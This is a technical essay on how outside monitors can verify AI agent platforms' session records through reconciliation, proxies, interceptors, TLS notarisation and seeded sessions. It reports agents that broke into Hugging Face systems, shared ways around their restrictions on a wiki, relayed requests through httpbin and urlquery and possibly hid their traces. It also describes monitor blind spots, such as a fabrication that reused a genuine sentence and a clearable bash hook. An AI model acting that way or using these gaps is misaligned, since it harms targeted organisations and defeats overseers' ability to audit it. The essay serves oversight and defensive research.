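Dropping the assumption only adds possible worlds, so the pairs of worlds behind Corollaries 1 and 3 still exist and both results still hold. But Proposition 1 becomes harder to apply, because an entry in the platform's log no longer proves that the agent acted. In State C, the gateway's record shows that tx-23 left the shared account, but only the agent's log identifies the agent as the sender. If the firm could have invented that log entry, an employee may have sent the email and the firm may have blamed the agent. The verdict is then undecidable unless the gateway also identifies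 the sender. Companies seldom have a reason to invent evidence against themselves, so a damaging entry can still be useful evidence as an admission, but a monitor should check whether the entry protects someone else.

Support is still possible if the gateway and the authorisation server are independent. The monitor can treat every email from the agent's account as in scope and check each against the grant log, without relying on the agent's log. This works only if the agent has no other way to send email.

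The monitor can look for invented entries by reconciliation, which means matching two records entry by entry in both directions. If an email appears in the agent's log but not in a complete gateway log, the entry may be invented or may record a failed attempt to send. Reconciliation can't check an action that leaves no trace elsewhere, such as reading a file in the platform's own workspace.

Reading the record more carefully cannot replace this comparison. Brandes separates conformance (a record has the required form) from fidelity (its contents are true). Software can check conformance, but checking fidelity requires evidence from outside the record. In tests on synthetic records, a format check rejected every record from which Brandes had deleted a required property, but it accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all empty.

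### The *Hearsay* experiment

Dai and colleagues compared a hash chain the harness kept about itself with a log kept outside the harness, using the 28 falsified aider runs described earlier (14 with an omission and 14 with an invention). The tasks were software repairs, some modelled on production incidents and others taken from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

The researchers wrapped the one function that writes the model's replies to aider's chat history in a small piece of code. In the omission runs, this code kept a reply out of the history. In the invention runs, it added a paragraph at the end in which the agent supposedly reported that it had rerun the tests and they had all passed.

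The hash chain flagged none of the 28 records because both faults occurred before hashing. The hash function never received an omitted reply, and it processed an invented paragraph like any other text.

The outside log had a different source. One part copied the traffic between aider and the model, and another recorded the processes that ran and the files that changed. The researchers then reconciled it with aider's record:

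- Looking for entries in the outside log that were missing from aider's record, they found all 14 omitted replies.
- Looking for entries in aider's record that were missing from the outside log, they found all 14 invented paragraphs.

Neither comparison flagged anything in 28 unaltered aider records. This control matters because a check that flagged every record would also have caught all 28 faults. In the first set of runs, aider had write access to the outside log but did not use it. The researchers repeated all 28 runs without that access and got the same counts.

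The omission runs illustrate Corollary 3. The invention runs go beyond Zhao's model and show why a monitor should decide on its question first. When the researchers asked one AI model only what had happened in a run, it quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. It flagged all 14 when they asked whether the record was faithful, but it also doubted several faithful records.

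The 28 runs were an easy test because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs from three harnesses. The two comparisons caught 64 of 66 altered records. They also flagged 15 records that the researchers had not altered, but none of these was a false alarm, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from each one.

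The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and the outside log and had it try 100 times to insert a fabrication without being detected. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the original rule checked only whether a text had occurred, not how often, while all 65 attempts with new text failed. A one-line fix to the rule, made after the first 50 attempts, caught all of the next 50. The fixed rule also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

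The comparisons skip text attributed to the user because the outside log has no independent source for what a person typed, so they would miss the change from "no" to "yes" in the folder session. Such a log can help settle whether the model produced a given reply, but not whether a person approved an action.

The runs were also short, at most seven minutes each, and the researchers operated the outside log themselves. If a platform operated it, the monitor would again depend on the platform's honesty.

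### When the platform runs the gateway

Zhao's email case has this weakness for an outside monitor. Other teams in the same firm run the independent writers. The IT department exports the gateway's log, and the identity team exports the grant log. These logs may be enough for an auditor who doubts the agent's team but trusts the firm. For a monitor who doubts the firm, all three records come from one source. The firm could delete the fourth email from the gateway's log, and the remaining records would agree. It could also add a grant for tx-23 to make the violation in State C look like compliance.

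Commercial logging services can have the same problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in its cloud, provides hashes for checking log files but relies on trust in Amazon as the operator. That trust does not help if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

Signed receipts for individual actions do not solve the problem if the platform holds the signing key. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes two receipt schemes. In Agent Receipts, the agent platform signs. In an Internet-Draft by Tom Farley, a relay between the agent and its tools signs on behalf of the relay's operator. The paper proposes instead that the receiver of an action attest to it.

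Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it withstands:

- **Grade 0** is the agent's own account, which withstands nobody.
- **Grade 1** is a log that the provider controls. It can expose tampering by the agent, but not by the operator or provider.
- **Grade 2** adds signatures and outside witnesses to the log's hashes. It exposes later rewriting, but not an entry that the provider fabricated before committing to it.
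- **Grade 3** requires the system to produce the record in attested hardware or with verifiable computation, which is meant to expose such fabrications too.

An audit's evidence gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If the firm controls all three logs in the March case and no outsider holds a checkpoint, the audit's evidence would get grade 1 at best. The grade concerns tampering, not coverage, so even grade 3 evidence may not show whether an email was sent by another route.

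A monitor who doubts the firm could ask the recipients' mail providers for their delivery records. An email in those records but not in the gateway's log would show that the log was incomplete or that the email had bypassed the gateway. To contradict the March claim, the monitor would still have to show that the agent sent the email and that no valid grant existed. Records from known recipients could not confirm the claim, because the agent might have written to someone else.

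## Keeping a record of one's own

Once a dispute has begun, a monitor can use only the evidence that someone kept. Before then, a monitor or customer can start an outside record without the platform's help. The easiest method is to keep early copies of the records the platform exports. The other methods capture events as they pass through the client, a proxy, a gateway or the network boundary, with each generally taking more work than the one before.

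### Early copies of exported records

The monitor downloads each session soon after it happens, keeps the file unchanged, and records the time and the hash. Later it downloads the same session again and compares the two versions. If someone changed an entry in between, the early copy still contains the original wording.

The monitor should hash each entry separately rather than rely on one hash of the whole file. Anthropic's interface rebuilds a transcript for every request, so a change in how it shortens or labels entries could alter the file's hash even if nobody has touched the stored data. The monitor should also keep the file, because a hash can show that an entry changed but not what it used to contain.

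The monitor may later have to show that it did not write the "early" copy after the dispute began. It can send a hash of the copy to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the current time without seeing the record itself. The signature shows that the monitor held that exact file by then, but not that the file came from the platform.

Suppose a monitor downloads every session on the hour, and at 10:07 the user in the earlier folder session refuses permission to delete the archive. The monitor first copies that answer at 11:00, so it has no copy for 53 minutes. The table shows what happens if someone changes "no" to "yes" during or after that interval.

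| Time of the edit | Answer in the 11:00 copy | Answer in the 15:00 copy | What the monitor can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:40 | Yes | Yes | Nothing, because the copies agree |
| 14:20 | No | Yes | Someone changed the answer between 14:00 and 15:00 |

The second row is for a monitor that downloads the old session again every hour. A monitor that did this weekly would find the same edit but could tell only which week it happened.

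The exposed interval also depends on how long the platform takes to make a new entry available. If the monitor downloads every *T* minutes and an entry takes *d* minutes to appear in the export, the entry is exposed for between *d* and *d* + *T* minutes. The average is *d* + *T*/2 if entries arrive evenly over time. With hourly downloads and a five-minute delay, the interval ranges from 5 to 65 minutes and averages 35. An entry written at 10:58 appears at 11:03, and the monitor first copies it at noon, 62 minutes after the event. Downloading every ten minutes would cut the average to 10 minutes.

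More frequent downloads shorten the interval in which the platform can alter an entry before it is copied, but they cannot eliminate it, because the platform always has the entry first. It could even alter the export while answering the monitor's first request. But a person can use the interval only by recognising within the hour that an entry is damaging, and an employee who learns of a complaint the following week is too late. Software that filters entries automatically can alter them before anyone knows of a problem. Early copies therefore protect much better against a cover-up after the event than against routine falsification by the platform.

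Early copies have the same gaps as the export. They also weaken privacy, because the monitor holds unmasked prompts and tool results, possibly past the platform's retention limit. If a user deletes a cloud session, the monitor's copy remains unless the monitor has its own deletion rule.

### Capture in the client, in transit and at the network boundary

The other four methods do not rely on the platform's export.

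| Where the capture happens | What it sees | What it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client (the program in which the user types) | The user's words and the replies on the screen | Tools that run on the vendor's servers, hidden reasoning, actions in a hosted sandbox | Everything the user types, including personal remarks |
| Proxy between client and model | Full requests and replies, including tool results that the harness sends back | The inner workings of server-side tools, reasoning that the vendor withholds, the real effects of a tool call | Prompts, files and any passwords they contain, all readable in one place |
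| Gateway for tool calls | The arguments and result of each call that passes through it | The conversation, hidden reasoning, server-side tools, actions in a hosted sandbox | The content of business actions, such as emails and database queries |
| Network boundary | Destination, time and volume of traffic | The content of encrypted traffic, hidden reasoning, and anything that happens inside one machine or on the platform's servers | Who contacts which service, and when |

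**Client capture** can help show what the user authorised, which the outside log of Dai and colleagues could not do. In the folder session, a screen recorder or browser extension from another supplier would record the user's "no". A log from the platform's own client would not be independent. A customer can limit the loss of privacy by recording only the agent's window.

A **proxy** relays traffic between the harness and the model and keeps a copy. The customer either configures the harness to use the proxy's address or installs a certificate on the machine that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. A proxy can recover material that Anthropic's export omits or shortens, such as a system prompt that the harness sends from the user's machine. But it also copies any false tool result the harness sends to the model, as the traffic log did in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. If the platform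 hosts the whole agent, this traffic never leaves the platform, so the customer cannot intercept it with a proxy.

A **gateway** can still log some of what a hosted agent does if the agent needs the customer's own systems. Suppose an agent in the platform's cloud has to change code in the customer's repository. If only the customer's gateway has a valid password for the repository, the agent must go through the gateway, which logs each change regardless of what the harness records. The gateway does not log the commands the agent runs inside its sandbox.

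**Network logs** contain the least detail, but they can show whether the other methods have gaps. If the firewall logs a connection from the agent's machine to a mail server not behind the gateway, the gateway's log is not a complete record of the agent's emails. The customer can also block every route except the proxy and the gateway. This makes it much easier to argue that no action took place outside the proxy and gateway logs, which a monitor needs to show before it can call a claim supported.

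### Interceptors on the agent's machine

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure describe a way to compare an agent's account of its work with logs from the machine it runs on. The agent writes this account itself, recording its intent, tool calls, observations and inferences at each step. In their example, an agent diagnosing a database fault reports checking that a network name resolves, finding a connection service down on one of three machines, revising its plan and tracing the fault to a lack of memory.

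Three interceptors record the agent's actions separately:

- **Tool servers.** Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for exchanging requests and results. A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and response.
- **Shell commands.** A hook in the command shell, bash, logs each command's name, arguments, time and process number before the command runs.
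- **Files.** A background program logs the time and path whenever a file in the agent's working folders appears, changes or disappears.

The agent can read these logs but has no permission to change them, and the host machine keeps them after the session. A program compares the agent's record with the logs, counting actions missing from the record as hidden calls and actions missing from the logs as possible fabrications. When an action appears in both, the program also checks whether the tool's name and inputs match. Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn.

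The program summarises the result as a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The score has five components: coverage of tool-server calls, coverage of shell commands, the rate at which tool names match, the rate of fabricated calls and the rate of hidden calls. The paper gives no formula for combining them and reports no measured scores, because the evaluation was still being planned.

A high score could mislead a monitor even if the program works as intended. In the folder session, the agent made three tool calls: it listed the folder, deleted the test files and deleted the archive. A record without the last call covers two of the three, or 67%. If the agent had also made 97 harmless calls and recorded them all, coverage would be 99%, although the missing call would be just as serious. A monitor should therefore read the list of unmatched calls before the score.

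The interceptors also have blind spots. The shell hook logs a command before it runs, so it does not record the result, and the file watcher does not log when the agent reads a file. If the agent runs a Python script that uploads data, the hook logs the command that started the script but not the upload itself. Vispute and Kadam write that the agent cannot disable the hook. But bash allows a script to clear a hook of this kind for the rest of its run, so a monitor should test that claim before relying on it. (The hook would normally log the command that clears it.)

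The design protects the logs from the agent but not from whoever prepares the agent's software environment and administers the host. That party could leave out an interceptor, edit the logs or replace the score. The logs are therefore independent only if the monitor, or someone else the platform does not control, prepares the environment and administers the host.

A customer that runs the agent on its own machine can meet this condition with respect to the model vendor. A regulator who doubts the customer would need a different administrator. On a wholly hosted platform, the interceptors would only add another log under the platform's control, which is grade 1 evidence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. Sending a live copy of the logs to the monitor would expose later edits, but the platform could still falsify entries before sending them.

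### Proving to others what a server sent

A monitor that has captured its own record knows where the record came from, but a court or an insurer does not. The platform could claim that the monitor invented the file, and the ordinary web encryption used for the download would not disprove that claim.

A secure download uses a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). The server first proves its identity with a digital signature, and the two sides agree on secret keys. The server then sends each block of data with a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. The client checks the tag with the same key and knows that the data came from the server, since the client did not write it. But the client could have used the key to compute a valid tag for invented data, so the tag does not prove the data's origin to anyone else. TLS does not sign the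 data it carries, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares a TLS session without a witness to a screenshot, which anyone can edit.

Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, solve this problem by bringing a witness into the session and splitting the MAC key between the client and the witness. The client gets the whole key only after it has committed to the data. In the case of an exported session record, the client is the monitor, the server is the platform's export interface, and the witness could be the insurer's expert. The protocol has six steps:

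1. **Joint handshake.** The server sends a signed public value, *s*·G, where *s* is its secret number and G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. The client and the witness both check the signature. They choose secret numbers *c* and *w*, and the client sends the server the combined value (*c* + *w*)·G. To the server this looks like an ordinary client.
2. **Split keys.** The server computes the shared secret *s*(*c* + *w*)·G. The client can compute only *cs*·G and the witness only *ws*·G, which add up to the same secret. The two then use secure two-party computation, a method for calculating with both parties' secrets without revealing them, to derive the session keys. The client receives the encryption key, but each of them receives only a share of the MAC key.
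3. **Request.** The client and the witness jointly compute the tag for the client's request. The client encrypts the request and sends it, and the witness does not learn its private parts, such as a password.
4. **Commitment.** The server's encrypted response arrives, and the client passes it to the witness. The client still lacks half of the MAC key, so it cannot have forged a response with a valid tag.
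5. **Release.** The witness gives the client its share of the MAC key. The client could now forge tags, but the witness already holds the encrypted response.
6. **Opening.** The client reveals the response or part of it, or proves a statement about it without revealing the text. The witness checks this against the encrypted response it received in step 4.

Small numbers show why the split works. Let *s* = 3, *c* = 4 and *w* = 5. The server receives 9·G and multiplies it by 3 to get 27·G. The client computes 4 × 3·G = 12·G, the witness computes 5 × 3·G = 15·G, and the sum is 27·G. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to recover *n* from *n*·G.

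These steps apply to a type of TLS encryption that uses separate keys for encryption and MACs. Another common type, AES-GCM, uses one key for both, so the client and witness split that key.

Revealing only part of a response protects privacy, but it also lets the client quote out of context. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank customer who sends customer service a message containing a false balance, views the message on the bank's website and reveals only those words, which did come from the bank's server. A user could do the same with an agent by typing a sentence that looks like the agent's own report and revealing only that sentence. Zhang and colleagues address this by having the client prove that the revealed words occupy the right field of the response. A monitor can also avoid the problem by revealing the whole response.

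### Witnesses, speed and TLS versions

TLSNotary is an open-source implementation of the same idea. Its original mode also splits the keys between client and witness. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a newer mode in which the witness relays the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy. The client then proves, without revealing its keys, that the copy belongs to a genuine session and that the client has not changed the data.

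Proxy mode is faster but easier to attack. Someone who can redirect the connection between the witness and the server could substitute a fake server. The platform also sees the witness's network address instead of the monitor's, and if it recognised that address, it could refuse the request or send a cleaner version of the record than other readers get. In the original mode, the monitor connects from its own address, and the server cannot detect that a witness is taking part.

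The witness has to be present during the session, so a monitor cannot obtain a proof now for last month's download. If the person who needs convincing acts as the witness, they do not have to trust another witness. Otherwise a stand-in, called a notary, takes part and signs a statement about the session. Anyone can check the signature afterwards, but they have to trust that the notary did not conspire with the monitor to invent the session.

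A monitor can reduce this dependence by getting statements from several independent notaries, presumably by downloading the record once with each. Splitting one notary's role among several organisations would protect better. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) lists this split among the ways to run a notary in practice, but TLSNotary wrote in June 2026 that it was not yet practical.

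Speed matters more to a monitor that wants a proof of every hourly download than to one archiving a few disputed sessions. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) measured a 1 KB request with a 2 KB response over simulated home, mobile and fibre connections. Outside a web browser, the original mode took 3.6 to 14.5 seconds and proxy mode took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. The original mode also had to upload about 30 MB before the session could begin, which takes about 52 seconds on a slow 5 Mbps connection.

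The largest response in those tests was about 51 KB, and an agent's transcript can be far larger. A monitor willing to reveal the whole response can give the witness the key for the server's side of the traffic once the session is over. According to TLSNotary, the size of the response then adds almost nothing to the client's work. This suits a monitor that wants to prove a complete export. The monitor can still hide the request, which contains its access key.

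TLS proofs already have commercial users, and *πCreds* (2026) reports that several implementations are in production and need no changes at the server. But Peer, a payments protocol that used them, has switched to attested hardware. TLSNotary, which competes with that approach, reports that Peer's verification time fell from about thirty seconds to under one second.

The server's version of TLS can also be an obstacle. According to its documentation, TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2. PSE, the Ethereum research group behind the software, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused on an undated roadmap page titled *TLSNotary*. Most servers still accept TLS 1.2. *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026) cites a survey in which 75.3% of websites supported TLS 1.3, and says that adoption still lags behind TLS 1.2. But a platform that switched off TLS 1.2 would block TLSNotary, whether or not it intended to. Zhang and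 colleagues designed DECO for both versions.

Proofs are also hard to combine with some gateways. *TrustedARI* (2026) considers a routing service that helps build an agent's requests to other services. With most notary designs, that service would have to read the requests in plain text, and the remaining design cannot assemble requests from several fields.

### What a TLS proof establishes about the platform

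Research on TLS proofs usually assumes that the server is honest and that the client may forge data. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and treat the server's response as the truth. A monitor checking an untrusted platform cannot assume this, because the platform runs the server. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project, warns that if the source serves false data, the notarised transcript will be valid but wrong.

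Suppose the monitor has a notary witness its 11:00 download of the folder session. If the record contains the user's "no" and the platform later exports a "yes", the monitor can prove to a court that the platform's own server sent the earlier version and that the monitor didn't invent it. But if the platform removed the entry for the archive's deletion before 11:00, the monitor would have equally valid proof that the server sent a false record, with nothing to show that it was false.

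The same technique can authenticate individual replies from a model. Grigor and colleagues apply it to agents whose host is untrustworthy but whose model runs on another company's servers. They cite cases in which developers posed as their own agents for financial gain. In their design, the host proves that each reply came from the model vendor. Proving this takes roughly two to five times as long as a direct call. Customers who run agents on their own machines could use such proofs if a vendor denied sending a particular reply.

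These proofs authenticate only the replies that someone presents. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can suppress or delay outputs, so a host could prove nine replies and withhold the tenth. They also assume that the model vendor's service works as specified. If the vendor substituted a cheaper model, the proof would still correctly show that the reply came from the vendor's server, but it would not show which model wrote it.

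## Checking the platform's record against records held by others

When an agent sends an email, changes code or makes a payment, another organisation usually keeps its own record. A monitor can compare the session record with these outside records even if nobody captured the session as it ran.

### Where agents leave traces

The table lists six common outside records, the details that help match each one to a session record, and a frequent trap in each.

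| Outside record | Useful for matching | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server log | Message-ID (a label that mail software gives each message), sender, recipient, time | One email to a list can produce many deliveries |
| Code repository | Commit hash, and the account or key that uploaded the commit | Whoever makes a commit can set its author name and date to anything |
| Cloud account log | Request number, access key, network address, time | Default settings often leave out reads of stored files |
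| Payment record | Transaction number, payee, amount | A payment can settle days later, under a different date |
| Web server log of a site the agent visited | Page requested, network address, time | The address may belong to a relay |
| Bill for tokens (the units of text that model vendors charge for) | Model, access key, token totals | Totals hide individual sessions |

A commit is a saved set of changes to code. Its hash depends on the resulting files, so two records with the same commit hash refer to the same content.

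The monitor should get each record from the organisation that wrote it, because the platform could alter a copy that it passes on. Usually only the account holder can request these records, so a customer can export its own mail, repository and cloud logs, but an auditor needs the customer's help. The owner of a website that an agent merely visited may refuse a request, or may have deleted its logs after a few weeks.

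The token bill is the only record in the table that also covers sessions in which the agent interacted with nothing outside the platform. Comparing it with transcripts takes care, because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. For example, a session might have 2,000 tokens of standing instructions and tool definitions, a 100-token request, a 50-token reply that calls a tool, an 800-token result and a 60-token final reply. The text adds up to 3,010 tokens, but the first call sends 2,100 tokens and the second sends 2,950, so the vendor counts 5,050 input tokens and 110 output tokens. Hidden reasoning and repeated calls add more tokens to the bill.

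If a monitor can explain a daily bill of two million tokens only to within 2%, the 40,000 unexplained tokens could include seven sessions of this size. Bills are therefore better for detecting large omissions than a single missing session. They are independent evidence only if the platform buys its model from another company. A company that runs both the agent and the model writes both records, although hiding a session from both would usually mean not charging for it.

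### Matching entries in both directions

Reconciliation starts from two lists of events and ends with a list of entries that have no partner. A monitor can do it in six steps:

1. **Set the scope.** Write down the accounts, the period and the kinds of action. Include a margin on either side of the period, so that a late entry still finds its partner.
2. **Align the clocks.** Convert all times to one time zone. Then take a few events that have the same identifier in both records and compare their times. A constant difference points to a clock error or a regular delay, and the monitor can correct for it.
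3. **Match by identifier.** Pair entries that share a Message-ID, commit hash or transaction number, and check that the content agrees too.
4. **Match the rest by content and time.** Recipient, amount, file name and attachment hash all help. Label these matches "probable".
5. **Use each entry only once.** Otherwise one real email could account for two entries in the session record. A fabrication that reused a genuine sentence got past the first rule of Dai and colleagues in this way.
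6. **List and investigate what remains on each side.** Fix the list before asking the platform about it, so that its explanation cannot influence the matching.

In the invented example below, a firm's agent fixes a fault in the firm's code, emails a client and pays a supplier.

| Session record | Outside record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10, uploads commit a41f | Code host, 09:02:12: agent's account uploads a41f | Match by identifier |
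| 09:05:40, sends email m-77 | Mail server, 09:08:41: accepts m-77 | Match by identifier; the times differ by about three minutes |
| 09:09:30, emails the same client again, no identifier | Mail server, 09:12:31: accepts m-78 for that client | Probable match, with the same time difference |
| 09:14:20, pays a supplier $40 | Payment provider: no entry | Session record only |
| No entry | Code host, 09:20:05: agent's account uploads c93e | Outside record only |

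The payment may have failed, may not have settled yet, or may never have happened. The monitor can look for an error in the tool result and check the payment provider's record again a few days later.

The unmatched commit, c93e, may be more serious. Like the fourth email in Zhao's case, it could have come from the agent or from a person using the agent's account. The code host's log may show which key uploaded the commit, and the commit shows which lines changed. If those lines also appear in one of the model's replies, the agent is the more likely author, though a developer could have copied them from the reply.

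A shared account can also hide a false entry in the platform's log, because an email sent by a colleague may seem to match a logged email that the agent never sent. A customer can prevent much of this confusion by giving each agent its own account and key.

Times alone rarely identify an event. If a shared mailbox sends 60 emails an hour and the monitor accepts any delivery within two minutes of the agent's entry, that four-minute window will contain four unrelated emails on average. With accurate clocks, the monitor could accept only deliveries within two seconds, and an unrelated email would fall in the window about 6% of the time. If a clock drifts, the monitor has to recalculate the correction at several points in the period.

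Repeated actions are also hard to tell apart without identifiers. If the session record contains three identical reminders to a client and the mail server accepted two, the monitor can tell that one reminder has no matching entry in the mail log, but not which one. Even that finding depends on the mail log being complete.

### Agent activity that outsiders found first

In 2026, outsiders' records repeatedly exposed activity by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI had disclosed it or recognised it as its own. These cases show that outside records can add a lot to a company's public account. The outsiders could not check whether OpenAI's internal records were complete, because they did not have its session records.

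They also show that attribution requires establishing separately that the event happened, that an AI agent caused it, which company's model the agent used, and who was running the agent.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its production systems. The company used more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack to reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials the agent had touched. It did not know which model the agent used.

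According to the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack. On 19 July, OpenAI linked a break-in on its own internal systems to its cyber evaluations. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which led OpenAI to realise that both companies were looking at the same incident.

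OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible for the attack, which happened during an internal test. It also said that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. The attack had already become public through Hugging Face's records before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

Each company then added events from its own investigation. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a second report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to a passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the report covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company reconstructed from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The true total may be higher, because the figure includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover. On 28 July, OpenAI added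 that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, using one account as a relay and another to store data.

**The German-language wiki** was discovered through public records. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 September that they had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSE Wiki, an old site with almost no human activity. The agents had a timed research task and were supposed to read the web without writing to it, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

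The researchers had several kinds of evidence for who ran the agents, none of them conclusive alone:

- The agents used more than 3,700 names, such as "OpenAIResearcher". But anyone can choose such a name.
- About 98.5% of some 17,000 edits came from network addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure. OpenAI uses this cloud service, but so do many other companies.
- Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a read request from an address that OpenAI lists for its page-fetching tool. This points to OpenAI's models, but a customer could also have been running them.
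- On 21 June, addresses registered to OpenAI began to visit the pages. The agents' edits stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a few in early July.

OpenAI first said it could not respond to a report it had not seen, according to Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions*. It acknowledged the incident on 5 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) quotes its statement that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

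OpenAI's statement confirms that the agents were its own, but it does not confirm the number of posts or the researchers' view that OpenAI probably intervened to stop them.

The wiki would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's session records. Some agents put dates in their names, as in "OAIResearchMar26", but Von Arx and colleagues think that the task gave each agent a random date. A monitor who matched records by those dates would search the wrong dates in the session records. DSE Wiki's stated policy was to save edits over 64 characters, and a few deleted pages are unrecoverable, so a genuine post in OpenAI's records might have no match on the wiki.

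Investigators inside OpenAI had been looking at a different period. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents from training. The outside researchers' first report was also incomplete. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers had found agents on 12 more websites, with activity before and after the period the first report covered.

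The figure of 55 websites comes from Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 hours of work using only public data. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports the count of 55, gives the period as March to 20 September, and notes that most of the data was public.

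One technique in the report shows how a relay can defeat ordinary matching. The agents' sandbox had no full web browser, so they combined two public services to get one. Httpbin can turn code inside a link into a web page. Urlquery opens links in a browser and publishes a report on what happened. An agent put a small program into an httpbin link and submitted the link to urlquery. Urlquery's browser ran the program, which fetched data from the target website and copied it into the page title. The agent then read the title in urlquery's report.

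The target's server log would normally show urlquery's address, not OpenAI's. The session record would show contact with httpbin and urlquery, and the target's address would appear only inside the program. A monitor that only compared lists of visited sites would miss the connection, so the monitor also has to search the content of tool calls.

Majid and colleagues found attempts to read configuration files on one site and to attack a US Department of Education database, but no evidence that these attempts succeeded. They could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the agents had opened private accounts on urlquery, and Asymmetric could not establish whether they meant to hide their activity. On the missing evidence, Antena 3's *Au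 acționat ca niște hackeri umani* reports Majid as saying that OpenAI has the main access to the agents' reasoning and that the targets hold some other records.

The attribution for the 55 sites is mostly inference. In the reply quoted by Yeni Şafak, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the list. It said it was reviewing activity and notifying affected organisations, and that most of the activity involved routine research.

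In a related case, the Australian government has confirmed that an OpenAI model accessed public and non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* (2026). OpenAI notified the responsible agency on 10 September. For another Australian site, the research group Transluce relied partly on similarities to a group of agents already linked to OpenAI, which is weaker evidence.

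An organisation that investigates its own servers may still be unable to establish whose agents accessed them. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes test edits, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool and millions of automated requests. The foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, "believes" that OpenAI's agents were responsible but says that attribution was difficult. It also says the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. OpenAI replied that its review had not yet verified whether its agents caused the outage, according to Mint's *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage*. Comparing OpenAI's session records with Wikimedia's records could help settle whether OpenAI's agents were responsible for the activity and whether they contributed to the outage.

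### Seeded sessions

Some sessions leave no trace on outside systems. A monitor can test whether the platform omits such sessions by starting some itself, known as seeded sessions. The monitor privately records the time, account, prompts and replies for each one, waits until the platform should have made its records available, then checks that every seeded session appears in the export with the right content.

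The seeded sessions must be a kind the export is supposed to include. Anthropic's interface, for example, leaves out Claude Code sessions that authenticate with an API key, so the absence of one would mean nothing.

If the platform omits a share *p* of all sessions at random, each seeded session has a probability of 1 − *p* of appearing. The probability that all *n* appear is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is missing is

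1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For an omission rate of 1% and 300 seeded sessions, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table gives results for other rates.

| Omission rate | Chance that at least one of 100 is missing | Chance that at least one of 300 is missing | Seeded sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | More than 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

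The same formula gives an upper bound on the omission rate when no seeded sessions are missing. If all 100 appear, the monitor solves (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 to find the rate *p* at which that result would have had only a 5% chance. This gives *p* ≈ 2.95%, so the 95% upper bound is about 3%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of seeded sessions.

This means that if the true omission rate were 3% or more, a test like this would find nothing missing at most about 5% of the time. It does not mean that the platform omits 3% of sessions, or that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3%. A rate below 3% could still be serious, since a platform with 10,000 sessions a month could omit 200 of them and remain under the bound.

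The calculation also assumes that omissions are independent. If a fault deletes everything from one afternoon, 300 seeded sessions from a different afternoon will all appear. The monitor should spread the seeded sessions over the whole period and across accounts and task types.

#### When the platform recognises the seeded sessions

A platform that can recognise every seeded session can keep the records of all of them and omit any others. The monitor will then find no seeded session missing, whether it starts 300 or 30,000.

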